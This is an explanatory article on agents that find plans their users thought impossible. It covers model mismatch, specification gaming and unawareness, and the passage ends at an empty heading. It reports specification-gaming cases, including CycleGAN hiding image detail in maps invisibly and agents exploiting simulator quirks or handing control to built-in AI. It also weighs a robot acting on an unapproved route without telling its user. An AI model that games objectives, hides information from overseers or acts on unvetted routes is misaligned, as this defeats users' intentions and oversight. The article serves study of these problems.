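# When a more capable agent finds a route its user believed impossible

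## One task, two models of what is possible

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that chooses actions to pursue an objective set by a user. The user sets the objective with some beliefs about what the agent can do and what its actions lead to. An agent with better information, or more computing power to search for plans, may find a plan that the user never forbade because they thought it was impossible or never thought of it. This situation comes up in robot planning, the design of objectives for machine learning, the economics of contracts and the law of agency.

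In this example, a hospital robot carries medicine from the pharmacy to a ward. It earns 20 points for the delivery and loses 1 point for every minute on the way. The user knows two routes, corridor A at 10 minutes and corridor B at 14, and believes that an old service tunnel is sealed. The tunnel is open, and the robot's map shows this. The tunnel route takes 4 minutes and passes through a sterile store.

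| Route | Minutes | Score in the user's model | Score in the robot's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor A | 10 | 20 − 10 = 10 | 10 |
| Corridor B | 14 | 20 − 14 = 6 | 6 |
| Service tunnel | 4 | no delivery | 20 − 4 = 16 |

The scoring rule is the same in both columns, but the best plan is different. A user who reasons correctly from what they know will predict corridor A, because in their model a robot that tried the tunnel would stop at a wall and keep losing a point a minute. But the robot will take the tunnel if it plans correctly from its map.

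A new route is a plan, like this one, that is possible in the agent's model but absent from the user's. The gap in the instructions is a silent exclusion. The user left out the tunnel because using it seemed impossible, and never weighed the six minutes saved against a trip through the sterile store.

### Plans, models and rewards

A plan is a sequence of actions. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) describes each action by its preconditions, which are the facts that must hold before the agent can take it, and its effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. A plan is valid if carrying it out ends in a state that meets the goal, and optimal if no valid plan has a lower cost. "Drive through the tunnel" has the precondition "the tunnel is open". The four-minute plan is optimal if that fact is in the starting state and invalid if it isn't,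 even though the goal and the costs are the same in both cases.

The agent uses a world model to predict such things. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, defines a world model broadly, as a learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decisions, and adds that it need not capture everything. A hospital robot's model, for example, can leave out the colour of the walls. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, define it more narrowly, as an approximation, with bounded error, of the probability that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state. The narrower definition suits the hospital case because the disagreement there is entirely about which state each action leads to.

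A reward function assigns a number to what the agent does in each state, here 20 for arriving and −1 for each minute. A policy is a rule that picks the agent's next action based on its task and what it has observed so far. Unlike a plan, which fixes the steps in advance, a policy also covers what to do if a trolley blocks corridor A.

The standard way to put these pieces together is the Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the present state and the action taken. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, write it as ⟨S, A, T, R, γ, s₀⟩:

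- S is the set of states, such as the robot's position and whether it still has the medicine.
- A is the set of actions.
- T is the transition function: T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′.
- R is the reward function.
- γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. The hospital sums leave it out, as Zhu does for tasks with a fixed number of steps.
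- s₀ is the starting state.

Solving the process means finding an optimal policy, one with the highest expected total of discounted reward. Several policies can tie.

Mechergui and Sreedharan then remove the reward and call everything that remains the domain, D = ⟨S, A, T, γ, s₀⟩. Its main parts are the states, actions and transitions. (Richens and colleagues make nearly the same separation with their "controlled Markov process", which also leaves out the discount factor.) The separation is useful because which policy is best depends on the domain as well as the reward function.

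### The user's domain and the agent's

Dᴴ is the domain as the human user believes it to be, and Dᴿ is the domain the robot plans with. With the same reward R, ⟨Dᴴ, R⟩ yields corridor A and ⟨Dᴿ, R⟩ yields the tunnel. *Model mismatch* is a difference between the two models that makes the same objective lead to different behaviour. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) traces the need for explanation to the same situation, in which the agent's best plan is not the best one by the human's understanding.

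Mechergui and Sreedharan use the same states and starting state in both models, so the difference over the sealed tunnel has to be in the transitions. The probability of reaching the ward through it is 0 in Tᴴ and 1 in Tᴿ. Two of the five grid worlds in their experiments have the same structure. One contains a movable walkway that the human does not know about, and the other is a maze in which the human may be wrong about which paths exist. In *Human-Aware Planning Revisited*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati describe a rescue robot in a damaged building, whose commander outside has a map from before the disaster. Rubble has since closed some paths, and new ones have opened. They put the whole difference between the models in the starting state and keep the actions the same. Both ways of representing the difference lead to the same plans.

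Human-aware planning, the branch of planning research that takes people's beliefs into account, adds another model, the one the user thinks the agent has. Chakraborti and colleagues write it as Mᴿₕ, and it can differ from the user's own view of the world. A user might know that the tunnel is open and still expect corridor A because they think the robot is using last year's map. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) assumes that a person working with a robot has one mental model of the world and another of the robot's capabilities. Strictly, Dᴴ is the domain the user attributes to the robot, but in the hospital example the user assumes that the robot's map matches their own, so Dᴴ can represent both.

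The robot can only estimate what the user believes. Chakraborti and colleagues observe that if the user is wrong about the robot, the robot can use its estimate to work out what to explain. If the estimate itself is wrong, the robot can't detect the error on its own and has to seek more information. A robot that wrongly assumes the user knows about the tunnel will have no reason to mention it.

Sreedharan and colleagues point to another asymmetry. The agent's own model is meant to contain plans it can carry out, but its model of what someone else expects may include plans it can't. For example, the user may be waiting for the robot at the end of corridor A on a day when the cleaners have closed the corridor.

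Researchers have seen simulated robots move in ways they had thought impossible. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour in machine learning. In one, a team was looking for as many different gaits as possible for a simulated humanoid, sorted by the share of time each foot spends on the ground. The team assumed that a share of zero was impossible, since a walker has to put a foot down. They had also removed the rule that ends a trial when the torso drops too low. The humanoid immediately fell over and moved along on its hips, with its torso and hands in the air and its feet barely touching the ground. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) describes an older case, in which a six-legged simulated robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. Its designers had thought that walking without foot contact was impossible.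 The surprise did no harm in either case, because both teams had asked for variety.

In *BASIS*, Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026) annotated real conversations between programmers and coding agents, and judged about 47% of user instructions incomplete or incorrect for the underlying task. The agents recognised the discrepancy and adapted to it in only 19.1% of those cases. In the paper's illustrative case, a user reads an error message as a missing package and asks for a reinstallation, when the package is already there and the program is running in the wrong environment. That user's plan fails, whereas in the hospital tunnel example the user's plan works but a better one exists. The 47% is evidence that mismatches between users' beliefs and the facts are common, but it doesn't show how many of them contain a new route.

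### What "more capable" covers

The hospital robot has more accurate information than its user, but an agent can also have more actions. If the tunnel has a locked door and the robot carries a badge the user has forgotten about, Aᴿ contains an action that Aᴴ lacks. The agent may also search deeper. The user might know every lift and loading bay in the building without having worked out that three of them form a four-minute route. In that case, Dᴴ and Dᴿ are identical, and the route is missing only from the plans the user has considered. Mechergui and Sreedharan allow for this with a separate planning function, which gives the set of policies the user thinks the robot might choose from a given model.

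Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, varied such abilities separately, training agents on a stand-in for the true reward that they had made faulty on purpose:

- **Better facts.** In a simulated epidemic, more testing gave the policy a clearer view of infections. The stand-in reward stayed at a similar level and the true reward fell slightly.
- **Finer actions.** In a traffic simulation, more precise control of acceleration left the stand-in reward roughly constant and lowered the true one.
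- **Deeper search.** Longer training on an Atari game first raised the true reward and then lowered it. In traffic, larger networks learned to stop their car on the slip road for good, because this kept average speed on the main road high. Smaller networks merged.

Greater ability lowered the true reward in only five of the nine combinations of task and faulty reward. Every reward was faulty by design, so the experiments cannot show what greater ability does when the reward is sound and only the user's model is incomplete.

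A richer model can still be wrong in places. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent which does well enough on a broad set of multi-step goals must have learned its environment's transition probabilities, in the sense that one can recover them from its policy. Let p be the true probability of some transition, n the largest number of successive subgoals the agent can handle, and δ its failure rate relative to the best possible agent. The error in the recovered probability is then at most √(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))). With n = 51 and δ = 0.1, the error for a transition that happens half the time is at most 0.105, about a fifth of the true probability. For a transition with p = 0.01, the limit is 0.021, about twice the true probability. A robot could therefore succeed at nearly every errand and be badly mistaken about a rare event, such as the far door of the sterile store locking behind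 it, although it may know more than the bound guarantees. The proof assumes the agent fully observes its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to partial observation and to agents that randomise, though the model recovered from a randomising agent is less accurate.

Sometimes the new route exists only in the agent's model. Dharna and colleagues retell how David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a controller for the video game Doom entirely inside a learned model of the game. The controller found a way of moving that kept the monsters from firing and put out fireballs as they formed. The real game doesn't allow this, so a user who called the route impossible would have been right.

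### Specification gaming and two questions

Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies the stated objective in a way its author did not intend. The usual reference, *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), also requires that the behaviour miss the intended outcome. In one of its cases, the designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one and rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm turned the red block upside down instead. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) counts an action as gaming if the developers or users did not intend it and it scores highly on an evaluation function. In its experiments, every language model tested at both low and high reasoning effort gamed more often at high effort, but the effect was weak, and the error bars overlapped in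 three of six cases.

These definitions treat the tunnel differently. The medicine reaches the ward, so Krakovna and colleagues' wording does not cover the tunnel run if delivery was all the user intended. Under the 2026 wording, the answer depends on whether "did not intend" means that the user never thought of the route or that the user would object to it. Krakovna and colleagues place the flipped block on a spectrum with Move 37, the move by the Go program AlphaGo that surprised experts and helped to win the game, and concede that there is no objective way to tell the two kinds of surprise apart. Whether the tunnel run is gaming depends on whether the user minds about the sterile store, and the instructions do not address this.

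If the user does mind, there are two competing explanations. One is that the reward is wrong because it has no term for the store. A penalty of more than 6 points for entering it would make the tunnel score lower than corridor A. The other explanation is that the two models differ. In Dᴴ that penalty would have changed nothing, because no working plan goes near the store and the reward as written already produces the behaviour the user wanted. Mechergui and Sreedharan favour the second explanation, calling a reward misspecified when a policy that is optimal in Dᴿ breaks an expectation the user formed in Dᴴ. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (2025) applies the idea to unstated subgoals. If every route the user knows passes a desk where a nurse signs for the medicine, the user may never think to ask for the signature.

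Dharna and colleagues sort their cases into flawed objectives and weaknesses in the environment, but one case could have fit either category. Agents training to win skirmishes in the game StarCraft II learned to run out of the area in which they had control, at which point the game's built-in AI took over and fought for them. The researchers repaired the boundary, so the case was classed as a weakness in the environment. Dharna and colleagues remark that if the researchers had penalised the handover instead, it would have been classed as a flawed objective. The choice of explanation matters little to a designer who can apply either repair, but it matters more to an agent already working under a reward it cannot rewrite, because it affects how far the agent should trust the score.

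The other question is what the agent should do once it has found the route. Krakovna and colleagues ask whether designers can build agents that correct false assumptions instead of gaming them. The hospital robot has three options. It can defer, choosing only among plans that make sense in the user's model. It then takes corridor A and gives up 6 points a trip. It can flag the tunnel, telling the user about it before using it. Each minute of waiting loses a point, so after six minutes the tunnel has no advantage over corridor A. Or it can act, using the tunnel without asking. This option gives up no points under the reward as written, which doesn't count any harm to the sterile store.

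## Why the user left the route out

The hospital robot's user left the tunnel out of the instructions because they believed it was sealed. Other users might leave out the same tunnel for different reasons. The reason is evidence of what the user would want if they knew about the route, so it matters when the robot must choose between deferring, flagging and acting.

### Four reasons and a test for each

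The user in the original example has a false belief about the facts. Another user might never have heard of the tunnel, and so have no view on whether it is sealed. Someone else might know that the tunnel is open but underestimate the robot's ability, assuming it can't climb the step at the entrance. A user might also know that the tunnel is open and that the robot could get through, but not mention it because they presume the robot will follow the same norm as hospital porters, who wouldn't walk through a sterile store.

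To find out which reason applies, one can ask what the user would say on learning of the route.

| Reason | What the user would say | What their model lacked |
|---|---|---|
| False belief | "I thought the tunnel was sealed." | A fact about the world |
| Unawareness | "What tunnel?" | The idea of the route |
| Underestimate of ability | "I didn't know it could climb the step." | A fact about the agent |
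| Presumed norm | "But nobody goes through the sterile store!" | The thought that an agent might not share the norm |

For each reason, a different part of the user's model is wrong or incomplete. A user with a false belief assigns the tunnel route a probability of 0 in Tᴴ. An unaware user has no tunnel in their states or actions. A user who underestimates the robot may know the building perfectly and be wrong only about what the robot can do. A user who presumes a norm can have the same domain as the robot and be wrong only about which policies the robot would consider.

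Only the reply about the norm contains an objection. That user had a ban in mind and thought it too obvious to state. A user who says "I thought the tunnel was sealed" might go on to say "good, use it" or "keep out of there". They had no reason to decide until they learned the tunnel was open, so their silence was neither permission nor a ban.

### Routes the user considered and rejected

A user might also reply, "I thought about the tunnel and decided against it." The instructions might not mention the tunnel in this case either. But unlike in a silent exclusion, the user has made a judgement, which could be wrong, and an agent that takes the tunnel anyway overrules it.

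The best-known example is Move 37, which AlphaGo played in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Dharna and colleagues reprint an account by David Silver, who was in Seoul with the team from DeepMind, which built the program. The move was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an opponent's stone. Go players learn from an early age to play shoulder hits only on the third or fourth line from the edge. AlphaGo played this one on the fifth, and some players thought the operator had misplaced the stone.

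None of the four reasons fits this case well. The rules allowed the move, everyone watching could see the empty point, and nobody doubted that the program could place a stone there. In Markov decision process terms, the players had the right states, actions and transitions. They misjudged the value of one action because a rule of thumb that had worked for centuries was wrong in this position.

Yudkowsky (2016), in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins*, uses the term "unforeseen maximum" for a related mistake, failing to foresee where the best solution under the stated objective lies. Commentators expected a strong player to build up a visible lead in territory. AlphaGo's objective was to win by any margin, and territory was a poor guide to its chances. Experts thought the positions were even when the program was probably well ahead.

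Yudkowsky also observes that AlphaGo often chose a move outside those people were evaluating. This makes it harder to distinguish a route someone rejected from one that never came to mind. A professional who once learned "never on the fifth line" has rejected a whole class of moves, but may not have considered this particular one. Similarly, a hospital manager might have decided years ago that robots should stay out of service areas, and never considered what using a particular tunnel would save.

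The test by reply also has a limit, as one of Yudkowsky's examples shows. Someone in the eleventh century would dismiss the diagram of an air conditioner because they wouldn't know how pressure relates to heat. Their "that looks stupid" would sound like a considered rejection, although they couldn't evaluate the design. The replies in the table are therefore informative only for routes that the user can understand once someone explains them, such as a tunnel on a map.

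An expert who calls a strange move bad is sometimes right. Yudkowsky wrote most of the essay while AlphaGo was winning. After it lost the fourth game, he added a warning that its odd moves seemed to be mostly good moves that people couldn't understand, and a few bad ones.

### Why unawareness is not low probability

Unawareness is easy to confuse with thinking something very unlikely. Schipper's (2014) survey of the economic literature, *Unawareness*, defines it as a lack of conception rather than a lack of information. A person facing risk can list the relevant possibilities and give each a probability. A person facing ambiguity can list them but has trouble assigning the probabilities. A person who is unaware of a relevant possibility has an incomplete list.

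An obvious shortcut would be to treat an unaware person as someone who gives the missing possibility a probability of zero. An earlier paper, Schipper's *Awareness-Dependent Subjective Expected Utility*, shows why this fails, using the example of someone buying a firm that might face a costly lawsuit. The buyer can choose from three contracts, which are otherwise identical:

- Under contract 1, the buyer pays for any lawsuit.
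- Under contract 2, the seller pays for any lawsuit.
- Under contract 3, the seller pays for any lawsuit, but the buyer owes the seller extra compensation if no lawsuit happens.

Let p be the probability the buyer gives to a lawsuit, L its cost and k the compensation. For a buyer who cares only about average cost, contract 1 is worse than contract 2 by pL, and contract 3 is worse than contract 2 by (1 − p)k. Indifference between contracts 1 and 2 requires p = 0, and indifference between 2 and 3 requires p = 1, so no probability can explain indifference between all three. A buyer who is indifferent between all three has not taken in the lawsuit clauses. Unawareness shows up in choices when a person treats both an event and its opposite as making no difference.

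The test assumes that reading the contracts doesn't make the buyer think of a lawsuit. Schipper also discusses a version in which it does, and in that version, the buyer's choices reveal much less about unawareness. Similarly, asking a hospital manager "would you mind if the robot used the old tunnel?" makes them aware of the tunnel, whatever they answer.

Schipper adds that an outside modeller can still reproduce an unaware person's choices by giving zero probability to everything the person doesn't reason about, but these zeros don't describe a belief the person holds. The same caution applies to Mechergui and Sreedharan's grid worlds. A zero for the hidden walkway predicts the right plan both for someone who believes the walkway is fixed and for someone who has never thought about it, but it can't predict what either would say on hearing that the walkway moves.

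A user who believes the tunnel is sealed can still write "if it turns out to be open, stay out", but a user who is unaware of the tunnel can't. Auster and Pavoni (2024), in *Optimal delegation and information transmission under limited awareness*, study a principal who is unaware of some available actions and whose agent may have reasons to keep the principal unaware. If the principal lists only forbidden actions, the agent can take any action the principal didn't anticipate. A list of permitted actions prevents this, but it also rules out good actions the principal hasn't thought of.

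### A model with room for what the user has not thought of

Economists usually represent uncertainty with a state space, a list of every way the world might be. An event, such as "the tunnel is open", is the set of states in which it is true. A person knows an event if it holds in every state they consider possible. In *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998) asked whether such a model could represent someone who has failed to think of something. In their example, a person building a house doesn't foresee that city regulations will forbid the planned driveway. This person doesn't know about the regulation, and it would be absurd to say they know that they don't know about it.

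Dekel and colleagues set three requirements for unawareness:

- **Plausibility.** Someone who is unaware of an event doesn't know it, and doesn't know that they don't know it.
- **KU introspection.** Nobody knows that they are unaware of a specific event, although they may well know that they have missed something.
- **AU introspection.** Someone who is unaware of an event is also unaware of being unaware of it.

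They then add an ordinary assumption called necessitation, that people know whatever is true in every state, such as "the tunnel is either open or not open". Together, the four conditions rule out unawareness. Suppose the user is unaware of the tunnel. By AU introspection, they are unaware of their own unawareness. By plausibility, they then don't know that they don't know that they are unaware of the tunnel. But by KU introspection, "the user doesn't know that they are unaware of the tunnel" is true in every state, so by necessitation the user knows it, which is a contradiction.

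In symbols, let Ω be the set of all states, K(E) the states in which the person knows event E, U(E) the states in which they are unaware of it, and ¬ "not". The proof is then one line:

U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(U(E))) = ¬K(Ω) = ∅

Giving up necessitation doesn't help much. If people know whatever follows from what they know, the same three requirements imply that someone unaware of even one thing knows nothing. Dekel and colleagues found a three-state example that avoids both assumptions and allows some unawareness. They ruled it out with a milder condition, that anyone aware of a statement knows trivial truths about it, such as "if the tunnel is open, it is open". Under that condition, someone unaware of one thing is unaware of everything.

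Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, disputes the conclusion, arguing that an unaware person's knowledge violates necessitation anyway, so necessitation can't be used to refute the standard model. Rathke proposes a revised version of necessitation that allows for unawareness. Both papers accept that unawareness is incompatible with full necessitation, but they disagree about whether to revise the assumption or the model.

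Dekel and colleagues trace the problem to the standard model's use of states as both the analyst's and the person's descriptions of how the world might be. If the person has not thought of the tunnel, their descriptions should be less complete than the analyst's, omitting whether the tunnel is open or closed.

*Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004) builds this into the model by using many state spaces, ordered from poorer vocabularies to richer ones. Suppose the two facts that matter in the hospital are whether corridor A is clear and whether the tunnel is open. The richest space has four states, one for each combination. The unaware user's space has only two, "corridor A is clear" and "corridor A is blocked". A projection maps the richer space to the poorer one by erasing whatever the poorer vocabulary can't express, so "clear, with the tunnel open" and "clear, with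 the tunnel closed" both become "clear". The user is unaware of the tunnel because every state they consider possible belongs to the poorer space. They are also unaware of the possibility that it is closed, which is the main difference between them and a user who believes it is sealed.

The model can also represent what one person thinks about another's awareness. In an example that Schipper retells, a firm is worth 100 dollars a share. Its owner knows that a lawsuit might lower the price by 20 dollars, but has not thought of an innovation that might raise it by 20. A potential buyer has thought of the innovation but not the lawsuit. Each knows what the other has missed. At a price of 100, both are willing to trade, because the owner thinks a share is worth 80 or 100 and the buyer thinks it is worth 100 or 120. Standard theorems rule out such purely speculative trade between people who differ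 only in their information. A robot that knows its user has never thought of the tunnel is like the owner, who knows that the buyer has never thought of the lawsuit.

### What one new route should do to other beliefs

Once the user hears about the tunnel, they have to change their beliefs in a way that Bayes' rule doesn't cover. Bayes' rule describes how evidence eliminates possibilities and redistributes probability among the rest. It can't add a missing possibility or raise a probability of zero.

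Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, propose a rule for both situations. When new possibilities appear, the probabilities of the old ones shrink by the same factor, so their ratios stay the same. Suppose a user thinks a delivery of medicine will be on time with probability 0.75 and late with probability 0.25. They then learn that it could also arrive contaminated, which had never occurred to them, and give this a probability of 0.2. The other two probabilities fall to 0.6 and 0.2, so "on time" is still three times as likely as "late". In general, if the new possibilities receive a total probability of δ, each old probability is multiplied by 1 − δ. The rule is called reverse Bayesianism because it runs Bayes' rule backwards. If the user later ruled out contamination, Bayes' rule would restore the original probabilities.

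Karni and Vierø distinguish discovering new actions and consequences, which they call growing awareness, from discovering new links between known actions and known consequences. Columbus could have foreseen reaching India, turning back or sinking, but not finding a new continent, so the continent was a new consequence. Their example of a new link comes from the French attempt to build the Panama Canal. Doctors stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and the mosquitoes that carried yellow fever bred in the bowls. The doctors knew about the bowls and the disease but did not connect them. In Karni and Vierø's model, someone in this position had given the link a probability of zero, as the hospital user did with the sealed tunnel.

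The rule doesn't specify how much probability the new possibilities should get. *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* (Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum, 2021) shows that the rest of the distribution follows if the person learns how likely each newly discovered outcome of an action is, and if the outcomes of different actions are statistically independent. Independence is often doubtful. In a hospital, for example, one power cut could close the tunnel and stop the lifts. The paper also cites experimental evidence consistent with the rule, and a criticism that the model doesn't make definite predictions about observable choices after someone discovers a new consequence.

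The rule is least convincing when a discovery casts doubt on the source of the old beliefs. If an old floor plan led the user to think the tunnel was sealed, they should now trust the plan less, which could change how they compare corridors A and B. The user may also wonder what else they have missed. Chakravarty and colleagues mention later work by Karni and Vierø in which people expect their awareness to grow.

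### Documented cases by reason

The four reasons also help sort real cases. Most of the evidence comes from researchers recalling what they had expected, and in some cases the reason has to be inferred from how they describe the task.

**False belief.** The simulated humanoid that moved along on its hips is a clear case, because its designers had thought the gait unreachable, not undesirable. Dharna and colleagues explain that the usual limit on torso height, which ends a run when the robot falls, had prevented such gaits from being found. The limit saves computing time and helps the algorithm learn. If a robot walks well for ten seconds and then thrashes on the floor, the penalties for thrashing obscure the value of the good steps. But without the limit, a fall could be the start of a new gait. Their algorithm rewarded new behaviour and kept failed attempts as starting points for later ones,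 so hip-gliding didn't have to beat walking at first.

Mario Krenn also held a false belief about what his program for designing quantum optics experiments could find. In 2014 he gave it a virtual toolbox of lasers, beam splitters and other laboratory equipment, and set it to look for more complex forms of entanglement, in which the properties of separate particles are linked. The toolbox included two crystals that each produce pairs of photons. If a pair can be linked in three ways, such as both red, both green or both blue, two pairs allow 3 × 3 = 9 combinations. Krenn therefore took nine dimensions to be the absolute limit, but a week later the program had found a ten-dimensional state.

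Krenn had assumed that each crystal would emit one pair of photons. In the program's design, either the first crystal or the second emitted all four photons, and the two possibilities were in a quantum superposition. The program arranged the photons' paths so that they appeared to have passed through both crystals. Which crystal the photons came from then became an extra property that could take part in the entanglement.

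A user may leave out a route because they are unaware of it. Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that turns a steady power supply into a regular wave. They removed the capacitors, which normally set the frequency, to force an unusual solution. They scored each circuit on whether it produced a measurable signal, how close the signal was to 25 kHz, and how steady it was. One circuit scored almost perfectly, but an oscilloscope showed that its frequency was fluctuating rapidly.

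The circuit was a radio receiver. It used the printed tracks of the circuit board as an antenna, connected to an open programmable switch, and amplified radio waves from nearby computers. The scoring program sampled the output for 2 milliseconds, long enough for a 25 kHz wave to complete 50 cycles, and the radio signal was stable for that long. Bird and Layzell wanted an unexpected circuit, but there is no sign that they had thought of the computers in the room as part of the task. They surely knew that computers emit radio waves. In the economists' sense, a person can be unaware of something they know if it isn't in their mind when they set the task.

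A user may leave a route out because they underestimate what the agent can do. In a simulated game of hide-and-seek, hiders learned to lock ramps in place so that seekers couldn't use them to climb over walls. The seekers then learned to bring a box up to a locked ramp, jump on top and surf the box to the hiders' shelter. This worked because the simulator let agents apply a force to themselves whether or not they were touching the ground. The designers had chosen this way of moving the agents, but they don't seem to have realized that it made box surfing possible.

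A similar surprise came from CycleGAN, a neural network that learned to turn aerial photographs into maps and back again. Its training required the final photograph to match the original, and the network achieved this by hiding detail from the original in the map, in a pattern too faint for people to see. In one image, black dots on a white roof came back perfectly, although that part of the map looked plain grey. A map has much less detail than a photograph, so the network was supposed to fill in the rest from general knowledge, such as what a building looks like from above. Anyone who thought it had to work from the visible map had underestimated what it could store there.

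A user may leave a route out because they presume a norm against it. The first version of the hide-and-seek game had no outer boundary, and the hiders, who had a head start, picked up a wall and ran backwards with it forever. Children playing hide-and-seek don't need a rule against this. The researchers added a boundary and a penalty for leaving, so the case could count as a flaw in the environment or in the reward. The same is true of the StarCraft agents that ran out of their area of control.

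A more serious example comes from a tokamak, an experimental fusion reactor that holds plasma in place with magnetic coils. A learned controller kept the plasma stable by using coils meant for another purpose, which put heavy mechanical strain on the machine. According to Martin Riedmiller, a lead researcher on the project, a human engineer would never have used them this way, because engineers know it is a bad idea mechanically. Nobody had included that knowledge in the controller's training. The physicists acknowledged that the controller had found a new strategy and asked the team not to use it again. The team removed the coils from the controller's available actions and retrained it.

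### Which surprises were welcome

People welcomed several of these results. Go players now study AlphaGo's ideas, and Dharna and colleagues cite research which found that those ideas have improved human play. The humanoid's designers wanted as many gaits as possible and got one they had ruled out. Krenn's team worked out why the tenth dimension was possible and published the principle. It led them to a link between quantum experiments and graph theory, and several laboratories have since confirmed some of its predictions.

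Other routes were unwelcome. The hide-and-seek researchers wanted strategies that a person might try, but box surfing relied on a quirk of the simulator. The radio was useless as an oscillator because it depended on a signal from someone else's computer. The tokamak result was mixed because the physicists got the stable plasma they wanted, but with unwanted strain on the coils.

Surprise alone doesn't show misalignment. People are surprised when an outcome differs from what they predicted, whereas an agent is misaligned when it pursues something other than what they want. The tunnel run would surprise a user who is delighted to save six minutes as much as one who is horrified about the sterile store. Misalignment can also occur without surprise. CycleGAN's maps looked as its designers expected, and other researchers found the hidden signal only when they examined the maps closely.

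In the welcome cases, people could check the result against what they wanted before it could do any harm. Krenn and colleagues could work through the physics, and a Go game ends with a score. But the tokamak controller was running on a real machine that it could have damaged. A hospital robot poses the same risk if it takes the tunnel before reporting the route.

These cases can't show how often new routes turn out well, because Dharna and colleagues set out to collect surprises. *AI Finds A Way* is a sequel to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, whose contributors wrote down stories that had mostly circulated by word of mouth. Stories that people like to retell are likely to over-represent brilliant discoveries and absurd failures, and to under-represent small improvements, such as a robot finding a slightly better corridor.

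### Cases that fit two reasons

Nine dimensions was the limit for the arrangement Krenn had in mind, and Krenn wrongly believed it was the limit overall because he did not know of another arrangement. The program had rediscovered a technique, unknown to Krenn, from a famous experiment by Leonard Mandel in the early 1990s. A false belief and unawareness call for different explanations. Telling Krenn only that ten dimensions were possible would have corrected the number and little else. Once the team understood the technique, they could apply it to many other cases by hand.

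The tokamak case combines a presumed norm with an underestimate of ability. Before the experiment, the physicists doubted that a neural network could match controllers that had taken years to design, and they were amazed that using those coils worked. If they thought it couldn't work, they had little reason to forbid it. They also knew about the strain, which brings the case close to a considered rejection, but their objection came from general engineering knowledge, and they don't appear to have weighed this particular strategy before the controller used it.

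Box surfing could also have broken a norm the designers took for granted, since they wanted agents to play roughly as people would. If so, a designer who had known about the force rule's side effect might still have left it in, trusting that nobody would play that way. The surviving accounts don't settle which explanation is right.

The hospital user may also have two reasons for leaving the route out. They believe that the tunnel is sealed, and they may think, though they have never had to say it, that nobody should carry deliveries through a sterile store. While they wrongly believe the tunnel is sealed, the norm against using the store doesn't affect any decision, so they may not notice that they hold it. If the robot reports only that the tunnel is open, the user might reply "I thought it was sealed, go ahead", and object later when they find out where it leads.

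## Specification gaming as a mismatch between models

A user who believes the tunnel is sealed may care about the sterile store but have no reason to mention it. Mechergui and Sreedharan, computer scientists at Colorado State University whose theory of misspecified objectives centres on omissions like this one, argue that a user picks an objective by predicting what the agent will do with it. The objective therefore depends on what the user believes about the agent as well as what they want, and a false belief can lead them to choose one that produces unwanted behaviour.

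People's beliefs about an agent seem to shape the instructions they give it. In *Compass vs Railway Tracks* (2026), participants assumed that an AI system can't infer unstated context, question a flawed premise or decide what to do first, so they gave it prescriptive instructions. They treated specifications for a human colleague as the start of a conversation. The study doesn't show how often false beliefs about an agent lead to unwanted behaviour.

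### Goals that leave something out

Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Goal Alignment*, first worked out the idea for goals, which are simpler than rewards. In their example, a user asks a household robot for a cup of tea. The robot's shortest plan uses the nearest tea leaves, which are poor ones at the bottom of a cupboard. The user wanted good leaves but forgot to say so, or never considered that the robot might use bad ones.

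Let Gᴴ be the goal the user states and G* the goal they have. The stated goal is misaligned if some sequence of actions in the robot's model reaches Gᴴ without reaching G*, even if the robot would never choose that sequence. In the hospital example, "medicine on the ward" is misaligned for a user who cares about the sterile store, because the tunnel run gets the medicine to the ward but breaks the user's unstated condition.

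The tea drinker also tells the robot to fetch a ladder, climb it, take the good leaves from the top shelf and make the tea. The user doesn't know that the robot can't climb ladders. But the robot can simulate this plan in the user's model to find the final state the user expects, in which the tea is made, the leaves are good and the robot has used the ladder. The true goal must include everything the user stated, and anything else in it must come from this final state. If the robot can bring about the whole final state in some other way, it does so without asking. Otherwise it asks about individual facts, such as whether using the ladder matters.

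A general question such as "is tea all you need?" would probably fail, because the user can't imagine making tea without water and so would never think to specify it. The robot has to ask specifically whether the user would mind if the tea had no water in it. The same scheme handles things to avoid by treating them as negative facts. When the hospital user's plan through corridor A ends, the robot has not entered the sterile store, so this fact becomes a candidate for the true goal even though the user never mentioned it.

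Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the method on 25 standard planning problems, after deleting one condition from each goal. In 13 of them, the robot found a suitable plan without asking any questions. The hardest needed an average of 29.3 questions out of a possible 55, and the method saved few questions in Blocksworld, a set of problems about stacking blocks. To simulate the user's beliefs, they deleted preconditions and some effects from the robot's actions, so this user overestimated what the robot could do. The tea drinker makes the same mistake about the ladder, but the hospital user underestimates what is possible, so these tests don't directly cover routes the user believes impossible.

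### From expectations to a reward

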